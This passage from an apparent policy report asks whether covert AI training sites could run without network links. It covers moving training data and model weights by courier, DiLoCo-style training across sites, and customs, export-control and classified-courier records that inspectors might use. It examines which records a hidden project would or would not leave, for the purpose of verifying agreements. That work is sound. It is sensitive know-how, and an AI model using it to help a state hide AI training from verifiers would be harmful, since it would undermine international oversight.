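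The clusters could instead train for a whole day between exchanges. It is uncertain whether this would make the model worse, because experiments have used much shorter intervals. In the scaling study, exchanging more often than every 300 steps usually gave a better model, but the interval mattered less as models grew. That finding comes from models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than today's largest. If the trend continues, a trillion-parameter model might tolerate a longer interval than any reported so far. A day would be much longer still, and nobody appears to have tested such an interval at that scale.

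The scaling study is more encouraging about the number of sites. With an exchange every 30 steps, two learners training a model of 10 billion parameters reached a slightly lower error than ordinary training, and four learners reached a slightly higher one. Other results are less favourable. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely checked how DiLoCo models perform on real tasks after fine-tuning. The Decoupled DiLoCo team did check, and found that its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team also says that the nanochat group's version of DiLoCo was already worse than ordinary training during pretraining.

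Recent refinements do not cut the number of exchanges enough to help a courier. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval between exchanges during training, because each step alters the model less towards the end of a run and the learners then drift more slowly. The software measures how far the learners have moved and how well their changes agree, and lengthens the interval when both measures are within safe limits. It needed 27% fewer exchanges than DiLoCo. The same saving on DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps would leave more than 2,000 exchanges in 90 days. The pretrained model had only 215 million parameters, so even this saving may not carry over to a large run.

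An operator could also make each step longer by processing more text in it. For 300 steps to fill a day, each would have to last 288 seconds, at least 11 times as long as in the estimates. The scaling study found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches better than ordinary training does, but its clearest result was that doubling or quadrupling the batch did little harm with a single learner. Filling the day would take at least an elevenfold increase with two learners.

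Delay is also a problem. In the Decoupled DiLoCo system, a learner keeps training while its changes are being sent, and it gets the merged result back two steps later. More than 800 steps would pass during a six-hour drive. The system can skip a learner that fails to report in time, but a learner that returns after a long absence takes a fresh copy of the model from another learner. That suits a cluster recovering from a breakdown, but it would not help one whose work is still in a van. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes DiLoCo's exchanges as vulnerable to delays and temporary failures.

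A modest network line would solve these problems. In the scaling study's simulations, two clusters training a model as large as Llama 3 405B could synchronize every 300 steps and still compute 95% of the time with a line of about 13 Gbit/s, compared with 324 Gbit/s for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. A state that wanted to split a run between two covert sites would therefore be much better off with a leased line than with a courier, but a verifier could look for the line. Without a line, the state would have to fit the whole run into one building with one large power supply.

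Even developers with good connections favour single large sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes their effort to build giant data centers as a sign that splitting a training run across sites makes it much less efficient, though it adds that the size of the loss is hard to establish.

Reinforcement learning may be the stage of training best suited to exchanging data by drive. Thiergart and colleagues would allow weight enclaves in different buildings, but anything too large for the enclaves' limited connections would have to travel on encrypted drives. They accept that this could make it impossible to spread training over several places. The one possibility they mention, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange by drive. This makes some sense because much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating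 attempts at tasks, and a remote cluster can do that with a recent copy of the weights. Each day, one drive could carry 2.1 TB of weights out and another could bring several terabytes of attempts back. The attempts would come from a model up to a day or two out of date, and nobody seems to have measured how much that would slow the learning.

Couriers can at least move an unfinished training run to another building in a single trip, though this delays the run by a few days and doesn't make it any faster.

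### Using the model once it is trained

An operator that wants to serve many users needs a network link somewhere, though not necessarily at the training site. A courier can take the weights to a connected data center, which receives prompts and returns answers. The amount of text is small, since a service that handles a trillion tokens a day would carry about 4 TB, or an average of 370 Mbit/s. A courier could carry that much, but users expect a reply within seconds.

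Every place that runs the model then needs its own protection, because each is another place from which someone could steal the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes this protection as encrypting prompts before they enter the system, guarding the weights in the chips' memory, and keeping answers encrypted until they reach the right person.

The operator could instead keep the weights at the training site and add a link too slow to carry them out quickly. Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. At 1 Mbit/s, for example, sending out 2.1 TB of weights would take about 194 days, but the same link could carry about 31,000 tokens of answers per second. According to MIRI, Anthropic already includes such limits in its security measures, and similar limits on the connections between groups of chips could help to verify an agreement.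 The site would no longer be air-gapped, but an inspector would have only one slow link to monitor.

Using the model only on site requires no link. Researchers can work with it at terminals in the building, or colleagues elsewhere can send in a drive of questions and wait for the answers. A wait of several days would make a chat service unusable but might not matter for checking a large body of code or searching for new materials. On-site use could become more valuable if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, leading developers earn a growing share of their returns from models that do AI research internally. They designed their draft mainly for that situation.

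A covert site could therefore train a model and benefit from it without ever connecting to a network.

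## What records does a shipment of drives leave at a border?

A shipment of drives that crosses a border as cargo normally leaves a customs record of the sender, the recipient, and the type, weight and value of the goods. The record seldom shows what data the drives held. Drives in hand luggage leave less, mostly a record of the traveller, and foreign customs officers are not allowed to open a diplomatic bag. Export-control law adds few of the missing records, because the US controls in force in December 2026 mainly cover advanced chips, not the data sent to them or the weights that come back.

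### Cargo and parcels

The importer or a broker must file a customs declaration for goods sent as freight. The declaration lists the sender, recipient, quantity, weight and value, and classifies each item under the Harmonized System, a numbering scheme for traded goods that almost every country uses. Hard disk drives come under 8471.70, which covers storage units for computers. Solid-state drives normally come under 8523.51, and tape cartridges under 8523.29.

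Heading 8523 covers media "whether or not recorded", so a blank tape and a tape full of training text have the same number at this level. Some countries add digits that separate blank from recorded media, but even those do not show what is recorded. The codes are also broad, and the one for solid-state drives includes camera memory cards.

The invoice usually gives the maker's model number, from which an officer could work out the most data the drives could hold. Without it, the 82 drives in the earlier 10 PB example would appear as about 14 kg of solid-state storage worth roughly $4.75 million, or $350,000 per kilogram. That is a lot of money for a small parcel, but any company that buys large server drives receives parcels like it.

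A company that sends its own equipment abroad and wants it back can use an ATA carnet, an international customs document for temporary imports. The holder lists every item with its weight, value and usually its serial number, and officers stamp the document at each crossing. A carnet would give an investigator a better record than an ordinary declaration because it covers the same drives on the way out and back.

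Customs authorities also get information before the goods arrive. Before loading cargo onto a flight to the United States, airlines and freight companies must send the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, a description of the goods, the quantity and the weight. The European Union collects similar data, including a six-digit tariff code, for express parcels and post as well as ordinary freight. These systems are meant to find bombs and contraband, so officers have little reason to stop a box of drives going from one company to another. The data would be more useful later to an investigator who already had the address of a suspected site and could search for every consignment sent there.

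The exporting country keeps its own record. A US exporter generally has to file an electronic declaration for goods worth more than $2,500 under one tariff code, and a single 122.88 TB drive costs many times that. US law keeps these filings confidential, so a foreign inspector could not read them without the US government's agreement. The public can see only totals by code and country, and a $4.75 million shipment would be hard to notice in a large economy's trade in storage devices.

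An X-ray image shows the shape and density of a box's contents. An operator could recognise the drives, count them and compare the number with the declaration. Writing data to a drive changes neither its shape nor its density, so a full drive looks the same as an empty one.

### Duty on the drive and not on the data

Customs officers have little financial reason to ask what a drive holds. In 1984 the committee that oversees customs valuation, now part of the World Trade Organization (WTO), adopted a decision on "carrier media" that hold computer software or data. It allows, but doesn't require, countries to charge duty on the cost of the medium alone, as long as the cost of the data is stated separately.

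The decision's definition of a carrier medium leaves out integrated circuits, semiconductors and any article that incorporates them. This excludes solid-state drives and arguably hard disks, since both contain chips. The decision also leaves out sound, film and video recordings, so it covers a tape of training text but not a tape of video clips.

For everything else, the customs value is ordinarily the price paid for the goods, which might include the data if the buyer paid for that too. An operator moving its own drives has sold nothing, so customs officers have to use another method, such as the price of similar goods. Usually no ordinary duty is owed either way, because most countries with a large electronics trade belong to the WTO's Information Technology Agreement and don't charge it on storage devices.

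The declared value is a poor guide to what a shipment is worth to an AI developer. A drive holding the weights of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train could properly be declared at the price of an empty drive.

### Hand luggage

When someone carries drives in a suitcase, most of the record is about the person. Airlines send border authorities each passenger's passport details and, in many countries, the passenger name record, a booking file with the itinerary, contact details, payment method, travel companions and baggage information. In 2017 the UN Security Council required all member states to develop the ability to use passenger name records. These records could show that four colleagues flew to the same city with checked bags, but not that the bags held drives.

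These records also expire. A 2016 EU directive lets authorities keep booking files for up to five years, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they may not keep a passenger's file for more than six months without evidence of a connection to serious crime. An inspector who starts looking a year after a flight might find the file gone.

Whether travellers have to declare their employer's used drives depends on the country. If they declare them, an officer may record how many there are and their value. If they walk through the channel for people with nothing to declare and nobody stops them, customs normally has no record of the drives.

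Officers can also search the devices themselves. In the United States, a Customs and Border Protection directive covers drives, disks and tapes as well as phones and laptops. An officer can look through a device by hand without any suspicion. To connect equipment that copies or analyses the contents, the officer needs a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a legal violation or a national security concern. The agency counted about 47,000 device searches in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one for every 9,000 of the some 420 million travellers who passed through its checkpoints.

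An officer copying an 80 TB training corpus at an airport, one drive at a time, would need almost four days at 250 MB/s, the speed of a large modern hard disk. The officer could recognise web text or video clips on an unencrypted drive by glancing at the folders, though these would not be illegal in themselves. An encrypted drive would show nothing useful without the key.

### The diplomatic bag

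A government can send drives to and from its embassies in a diplomatic bag. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), the host country may not open or detain the bag. The "bag" can be any package, including a large crate, and the Convention sets no limit on its size or weight.

The Convention requires the packages to carry visible external marks that identify them and to contain only diplomatic documents or articles for official use. A government could argue that drives for a state AI project are for official use, and officers in the host country have no way to check because they may not look inside. If they suspect abuse, the host country can protest or expel diplomats.

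Governments disagree on whether the host country may X-ray a diplomatic bag, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not mention X-rays. In 1989 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that would have banned examining bags with electronic devices, but states never turned them into a treaty. An X-ray would reveal drives but not the data on them, so the dispute matters less here than it does for weapons or drugs.

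Consular bags have weaker protection than diplomatic bags. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963), officials with serious reason to believe that a consular bag holds something improper can ask the sending country to open it in front of them. If that country refuses, they can send the bag back.

A diplomatic bag still leaves some record. The courier, or the captain of a commercial flight who takes charge of the bag, carries an official document that states how many packages make it up. The airline knows the date and route, and often the weight. The bag's protection from being opened also depends on the paperwork. In 1984 British customs officers at Stansted Airport opened a crate that was not properly marked as a diplomatic bag and found Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister whom kidnappers had drugged in London.

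A diplomatic bag would be useful to a covert training site mainly for bringing home data that a government had collected abroad. The 82 drives that hold 10 PB would easily fit in one. The host country would know that a bag had left, but embassies send bags all the time.

### Sixty drives to Malaysia

In the best-known case of training data carried in hand luggage, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported the trip that June. According to its account, as retold in *Chinese Company Trains AI Model In Malaysia To Evade US Ban* (Chee, 2025), the drives held a total of 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and planned to train a model there and bring it home.

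The engineers spent more than eight weeks improving the data and adjusting the training program before they left, because large changes would have been difficult once the data was abroad. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 80% use, a 100 Mbit/s line would take about three months to send 80 TB, and a 1 Gbit/s line would take about nine days.

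The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters. If all of it were 16-bit weights, 300 GB would hold a model with 150 billion parameters. The 80 TB probably held far fewer tokens than the 20 trillion estimated earlier for plain text, because some of it was images and video.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that the company had trained a model in Malaysia the same way before. Its Singapore subsidiary signed the rental contract that time. When Singapore tightened its controls on AI technology, the Malaysian data center asked the company to register in Malaysia instead.

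Chee reports that the 60 drives held 80 TB in total, or about 1.3 TB each, which is an ordinary size. Tom's Hardware took the 80 TB to be the contents of each drive, which would make 4.8 PB in all, and TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* repeated the larger figure. That figure can't be right, because no hard drive on sale held 80 TB. Even 60 drives of 30 TB, a recent large size, would hold only 1.8 PB. The 80 TB that Chee reports would have fitted on one of the largest solid-state drives.

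The information came from people involved in the operation, not from customs. No account mentions a declaration, an X-ray image or a search in China or Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that the company split the drives among four people to avoid alarming Malaysian customs and immigration officers, so the travellers at least thought officers might notice. The account rests on one newspaper and its unnamed sources. It is reasonable evidence that 60 drives can cross two borders without any public sign that an official noticed, but it does not rule out a confidential record.

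Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025, after the press reports. Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips* reports that the ministry was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions within the law. It also offered to help any government that needed it to monitor trade in goods under that government's own export controls. The ministry does not seem to have published a result.

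A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China required its companies to follow local laws and opposed any attempt to force other countries to restrict cooperation with it, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Malaysia's later search for smuggled chips shows how little a government may know even about cargo that went through customs. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips but has required a permit to re-export US chips since July 2025. Its data centers did not have to say who used their computers. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said investigators would check customs records, shipping manifests and declarations to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI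 chip restrictions*.

On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. One reason may be that a tariff code for computers or their parts does not single out AI chips. If officials can't find servers full of expensive chips in their import records, they are unlikely to find a few dozen drives.

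Malaysia plans to make data centers report their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry is also collecting information on the data centers' customers. None of these measures would record drives that a customer brings in.

### When carrying data counts as an export

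Under US law, someone who carries a drive out of the country is exporting both the drive and any controlled information on it. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which covers both luggage and email. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export".

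Most training data is outside these controls. The regulations do not cover freely available information, including the public web pages in collections like FineWeb. Confidential technical documents, such as designs for advanced chips, may need a licence, depending on the subject and destination. The regulations generally apply to items that are in the United States, come from there or rely on certain American technology, so they would not cover spreadsheets and video clips carried from Beijing to Malaysia unless the files contained controlled American technology.

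Since 2020, sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software has not counted as an export if it stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, the encryption meets a recognised standard, and nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China). Giving someone the key, knowing that it will release the data, counts the same as giving them the data.

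The exemption suits companies that back up files on foreign servers. A courier could also use it to take an encrypted drive of controlled designs from California to a company's office in Germany without a licence for the data. Taking the drive to Shanghai to store it there would not qualify. The drive itself is still an ordinary export with the usual paperwork, which would not show that it held controlled data.

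### The control on model weights

For most of 2025 and 2026, the United States had a rule on exports of model weights that it did not enforce. The Biden administration issued this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule's changes included controls on advanced model weights. A new category, 4E091, covered unpublished weights that had taken at least 10^26 computing operations to train. The rule required a licence to export them to most of the world. A related provision extended the control to some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

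On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect that removed category 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

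The control would probably not have covered the Malaysian model even if the government had enforced it. Suppose each of the 300 servers held eight chips, the usual number, and each chip achieved 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. The cluster would then do about 10^18 operations a second and would need more than three years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Three months of training would come to about 8 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.

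On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), the letter followed reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

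The letters relied on two powers, one to set interim controls on emerging technology and one to stop exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers call both the target and the method new. In their reading, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the first letter, arguing that it went beyond the government's legal powers.

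The dispute is mostly about remote use. If the government can control a model at all, shipping its weights abroad on a drive is the easiest case, because something physically leaves the country. But the letters named particular models from one company. With 4E091 gone, the United States has no general licence requirement for model weights as such, though its sanctions and military-use rules can still apply.

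### Rules on chips and remote computing

US controls on AI mostly work by restricting chips, which customs officers can find and count. Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026. Registering a company in Malaysia or Singapore therefore doesn't let a Chinese firm buy the chips without a licence. Renting time on someone else's chips was treated differently, because BIS had long advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the customer.

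The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such renting. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight such chips each, their total would be about three times the limit.

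The rule also makes data centers keep better records of their customers. An exporter must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign to resolve (National Law Review, 2026). A data center that begins such a service after buying its chips needs permission too. Those already serving Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips now generally need a licence to go to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

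These provisions apply to chips, servers, and related software and technology, not to a customer's data or trained model. Under the rule, the visit to Malaysia could put the data center or its chip supplier in breach, but it would not change the legal status of the 60 drives. Someone enforcing the rule would learn more from a list of customers and a count of chips than from the suitcases.

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote computing, which suggests that BIS thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not passed its own version.

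A similar restriction may become law through the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which includes limits on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Chip Security Act, also part of the package, would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, but neither act would track drives. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of early December.

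### China's rules on data leaving the country

China regulates the data itself when it leaves the country. Its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, require companies to meet conditions before they send certain data abroad. The main conditions apply to personal information about many people and to "important data", meaning information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety.

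Since September 2022, a company has needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it sends important data out of the country. Under thresholds that the regulator relaxed in March 2024, it also needs one if, since the start of the year, it has sent out personal information on more than a million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers of personal information, down to 100,000 people, need a standard contract with the foreign recipient or a certificate. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, need an assessment to send out any personal information, with a few exceptions.

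China's rules on providing data to someone abroad make no exception for data on a hard drive. A company that applies for an assessment has to describe the data, its purpose, its volume and the recipient, which is far more than a customs declaration includes. If the law required an assessment, the regulator's file would be the best official record of a corpus leaving China. A corpus of public web pages, or of spreadsheets and video with little personal information, might not need one.

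Nobody has reported whether the company behind the Malaysian delivery applied for one. If it did, a foreign inspector would need Beijing's cooperation to see the file. Bringing the weights back into China would create no such record, because China's rules on outbound data do not cover incoming weights.

### Shipments that cross no border

A shipment within one country does not go through customs. A state that collects its data and trains on it domestically can move all of it without a declaration, a tariff code or a passenger file. The European Union is a single customs territory, so even drives sent from Portugal to Finland normally need no customs declaration.

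Border records are most useful when a project has a foreign part, such as data gathered abroad, a rented cluster in another country or drives from a foreign manufacturer. Most countries import their large drives, so customs may record the empty drives arriving even if the training data never crosses a border. The importing country can refuse to share its record, so a verifier would have to rely on the exporting country, which has no record of where the drives went after delivery. Information about later movements would have to come from carriers, warehouses and guards inside the importing country.

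## What traces does a shipment leave inside a country?

A box of drives that never crosses a border can still appear in the records of the seller, the sender, the courier, the gate guards, the storage managers and whoever destroys the drives. Nearly all of these people work for the site's operator or its government, so a foreign verifier would see their records only if the state agreed to share them, an insider leaked them or a spy stole them. Sales records are the main exception, because the seller may be a foreign company. The drives also record their running time and how much data has been written to them, and anyone who obtains a drive can usually read those figures.

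### One box, from purchase to shredder

Suppose a developer sends the 132 TB corpus from the middle case to a training site in the same country on two 122.88 TB solid-state drives.

The maker prints a serial number on each drive's label and stores it in the drive's electronics. The maker normally knows which distributor or large customer took delivery, and the distributor's invoice names the next buyer. The two drives cost about $116,000 at the retail price quoted earlier, if that price is in US dollars. A purchase of that size leaves records of orders, payments and deliveries, but it attracts little attention because large data centers buy drives by the thousand.

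Foreign governments can sometimes reconstruct sales of storage drives from the seller's records. In April 2023 the disk maker Seagate agreed to pay the US Commerce Department $300 million for selling more than 7.4 million hard disks to the Chinese company Huawei without the licences that US rules required. American officials could get the records because Seagate is an American company. Only three companies make hard disks, Seagate and Western Digital in the United States and Toshiba in Japan, so the two governments could in principle cooperate to trace the first buyer of almost any new one. Solid-state drives have more makers, and the Chinese ones may not answer a foreign verifier. Sellers of either kind of drive are unlikely to know where it went after the first resale or two.

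Loading the drives produces the most informative record of the journey. When staff plug in a drive, the server's operating system normally logs its model, serial number and the time. The copying software can also write a manifest, a list of every file with its size and checksum, so that the recipient can check the delivery. The manifest is the only document that lists what is in the box. The sender and the recipient hold it, so a foreign verifier would have to get into one of their buildings to read it.

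Staff may then close the case with a numbered tamper-evident seal. They write the number on the delivery note, and the recipient checks it on arrival.

A commercial carrier records the sender's and recipient's addresses, the weight, the time of each scan and the name of the person who signed. Police can usually demand these records, and a foreign government might obtain them if it has authority over the carrier's parent company. A government courier's log stays inside the government. The vehicle can also leave traces with third parties, such as toll payments, images from number-plate cameras and the location history of the driver's phone. These traces help only if an investigator already has a vehicle, a driver or a date to search for.

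Guards at the gate may record the visitor, the time and the item, and cameras may film the handover. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests modelling AI developers' buildings on the rooms where US defence organisations handle highly classified material, where armed guards control entry and whole zones ban phones, USB drives and fitness trackers. Ordinary contractors do less. Under *Safeguarding classified information* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a company that stores classified material must warn people at its doors that guards may search them, but it can choose whom to search by random sampling, so a gate log can miss a drive.

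Inside the site, the servers log the serial numbers again when staff connect the drives, and an inventory may list which drive sits in which slot. When the operator no longer needs the drives, it may have them shredded. The destruction company normally issues a certificate listing the serial numbers, which the operator keeps for its auditors. Nobody can examine a shredded drive, so the certificate may be the last evidence of what happened to it.

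| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Could a foreign verifier see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Invoice and serial numbers | Maker, distributor, buyer | Yes, if the seller's government cooperates |
| Copying | Server log, list of files | Sender, recipient | Only by inspecting one of their buildings |
| Sealing | Seal number on the delivery note | Sender, recipient | Only with the state's consent |
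| Courier | Waybill and scans, or an official log | Carrier or government | Sometimes, if the carrier has a foreign parent |
| Gate | Visitor log, camera footage | Site guards | At a declared site, if the agreement allows it |
| Reading and storage | Server log, drive inventory | Site operator | At a declared site, if the agreement allows it |
| Destruction | Certificate or register | Operator, destruction company or government office | Rarely, unless a foreign company does the work |

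### What official couriers have to write down

If a government classifies the corpus or the weights, secrecy law creates additional records. In the United States, eCFR's *Safeguarding* sets protection by classification level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, from lowest to highest), whatever form the information takes. A drive therefore gets the same protection as a paper file at the same level.

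eCFR's *Transmission* lets an approved commercial carrier take Secret material, and an overnight carrier must track the package automatically and cooperate with the government if something goes missing. Top Secret material may not travel by post or with any commercial carrier. Unless it goes over an approved communications system, an authorised person, a cleared courier or a government courier service has to carry it. A private company may therefore hold a tracking record for a Secret drive, but only the government and its contractors hold the records for a Top Secret one.

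A contractor that uses its own staff as couriers must list the items before each courier leaves and again on return, according to the eCFR. The courier carries a copy of the list. On a commercial flight, the courier also needs a letter giving their name, date of birth, height and weight, a description of the material, and the points of departure, transfer and arrival. If a shipment needs escorts, they get written instructions that name the recipients, the means of transport and the route. Together, these records describe the trip in far more detail than a customs declaration does.

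Receipts link a shipment's sender to its recipient. For a Secret document, another rule in eCFR requires a receipt with an unclassified description, the dates and the names of both parties, which the recipient signs and returns. For Top Secret material, the contractor appoints control officials, numbers each item, keeps a continuous series of receipts and takes an inventory every year. Two authorised people must destroy each item, and the company keeps the destruction record for two years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Control of Classified Documents* requires its own offices to keep a Top Secret register for five years after the last item on it has gone. An inspector who arrives after these periods might find no paper records.

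Contractors don't have to number Top Secret files individually when the files are on an approved computer system. The records therefore track the drive and may stop once staff copy the model weights into the cluster, where anyone with the right access can make more copies.

China's rules cover "carriers" of state secrets, meaning the objects that hold them, such as paper, discs and drives. The revised State Secrets Law, as published by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, 2024), defines a state secret as a matter of national security or interest that officials have classified by a legal procedure and that only certain people may know for a set time. The detailed rules, in a State Council order that took effect in September 2024, apply far beyond the military. For example, the petitions office of Yunyang county circulated the full text to its staff (云阳县信访办公室, 2024).

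Under the order, whoever sends or receives a carrier must count, number, register and sign for it. Carriers travel through the state's confidential transport and mail services or by another approved method. A designated person handles the receipt and dispatch of top-secret items, and at least two people must travel with them. Nobody may take a top-secret item abroad unless the state makes an exception. The organisation's own technicians normally do repairs, so a faulty drive would not usually go back to its maker.

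To destroy carriers, the organisation counts and registers them, gets approval and sends them to a unit that the secrecy authorities have set up or designated, although it may destroy small numbers itself. Henan province's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (河南省人民政府, 2025) directs governments at county level and above to improve their facilities for this work. The people who know that a drive was destroyed may therefore work in a different office from those who used it.

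Losing a carrier creates more records. The national secrecy administration's *泄密案件查处办法* treats a top-secret item as leaked if nobody finds it within 10 days of noticing it is missing, and a lower-level item after 60 days. The State Council's order requires an organisation that discovers a leak or possible leak to tell the local secrecy department within 24 hours, and that department must report it to the national one within another 24. Officials in Beijing could therefore learn of a missing drive within days, without any foreign government hearing about it.

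These rules create a trade-off for a state that wants to hide a training site, because every safeguard adds a document or a witness. For one Top Secret trip, an American contractor would involve the agency that authorises it, a security officer, the courier, control officials at each end and, later, two people to destroy the drive. A Chinese organisation would need at least two travellers, a designated receiver and someone to approve the destruction. If the state dropped these precautions, the drives would be more likely to be lost or stolen.

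But the rules exist to catch spies and careless employees, and their records stay with the state. American contractors may disclose classified information to a foreign person only if the contract specifies it and the responsible agency authorises it in writing. China's order requires a review and a confidentiality agreement before an organisation gives state secrets to foreigners. A future agreement could use these procedures to let inspectors read the registers, but a state with a covert site would have no reason to share that site's registers.

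Outsiders have sometimes obtained such records anyway. In 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from a Tehran warehouse where Iran had stored the archive of its past nuclear weapons work. Iran had halted the main programme about 15 years earlier, so the archive helped establish what Iran had done but came too late to help stop it.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

The best-known hand delivery of an advanced AI model went to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, a reasoning model. The model was for Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,500 Nvidia superchips. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026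 after visiting the laboratory that January.

OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but one 122.88 TB drive could hold more than 50 copies of the finished model in the middle case. The number of briefcases is therefore weak evidence of the model's size, since OpenAI may have sent spare copies or divided the files.

The plan was public months before the delivery. On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described the same plan and added that Microsoft would help. The laboratory's newsletter of 11 June, weeks after the briefcases had arrived, still described the plan in much the same words. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado. Neither that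 announcement nor the version from NNSA (2025), the government agency that oversees the laboratory, mentions how the weights got there.

The public knows about the briefcases because people talked, not because of a customs file or carrier's log. Vox doesn't name its source for the delivery, but Keating interviewed several officials at the laboratory. The story rests on one outlet's report, though it is consistent with the laboratory's announcements, and both parties had reason to welcome the publicity. The report is good evidence that developers move valuable weights by hand, but poor evidence of how often such trips become known, because a state with a covert site would have told its staff to say nothing.

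The classified-courier rules probably did not apply to the weights, which were a company's commercial secret. Venado was also doing open scientific work when the weights arrived, and it moved to the secure network only in August, according to Vox. That move had witnesses too, because several scientific projects lost access to the machine. Researchers at two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, share Venado, so the classified network presumably has wide-area links even though it is closed to the internet.

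Vox also describes a robotic magnetic tape library at Los Alamos for nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. The robot needs a catalogue of which cartridge is in which slot. This catalogue would be a good record of what the site holds, but only cleared staff could consult it.

### Counters inside the drives

Some records travel with the drive. Makers build in counters so that administrators can tell when a drive is wearing out. Solid-state drives that follow NVMe, the usual standard in data centers, report how many hours they have run, how many times someone has switched them on, and how much data computers have written to them and read from them. The standard counts data in units of 512,000 bytes, so filling a 122.88 TB drive once adds 240 million to the written count:

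122.88 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 512,000 = 240,000,000

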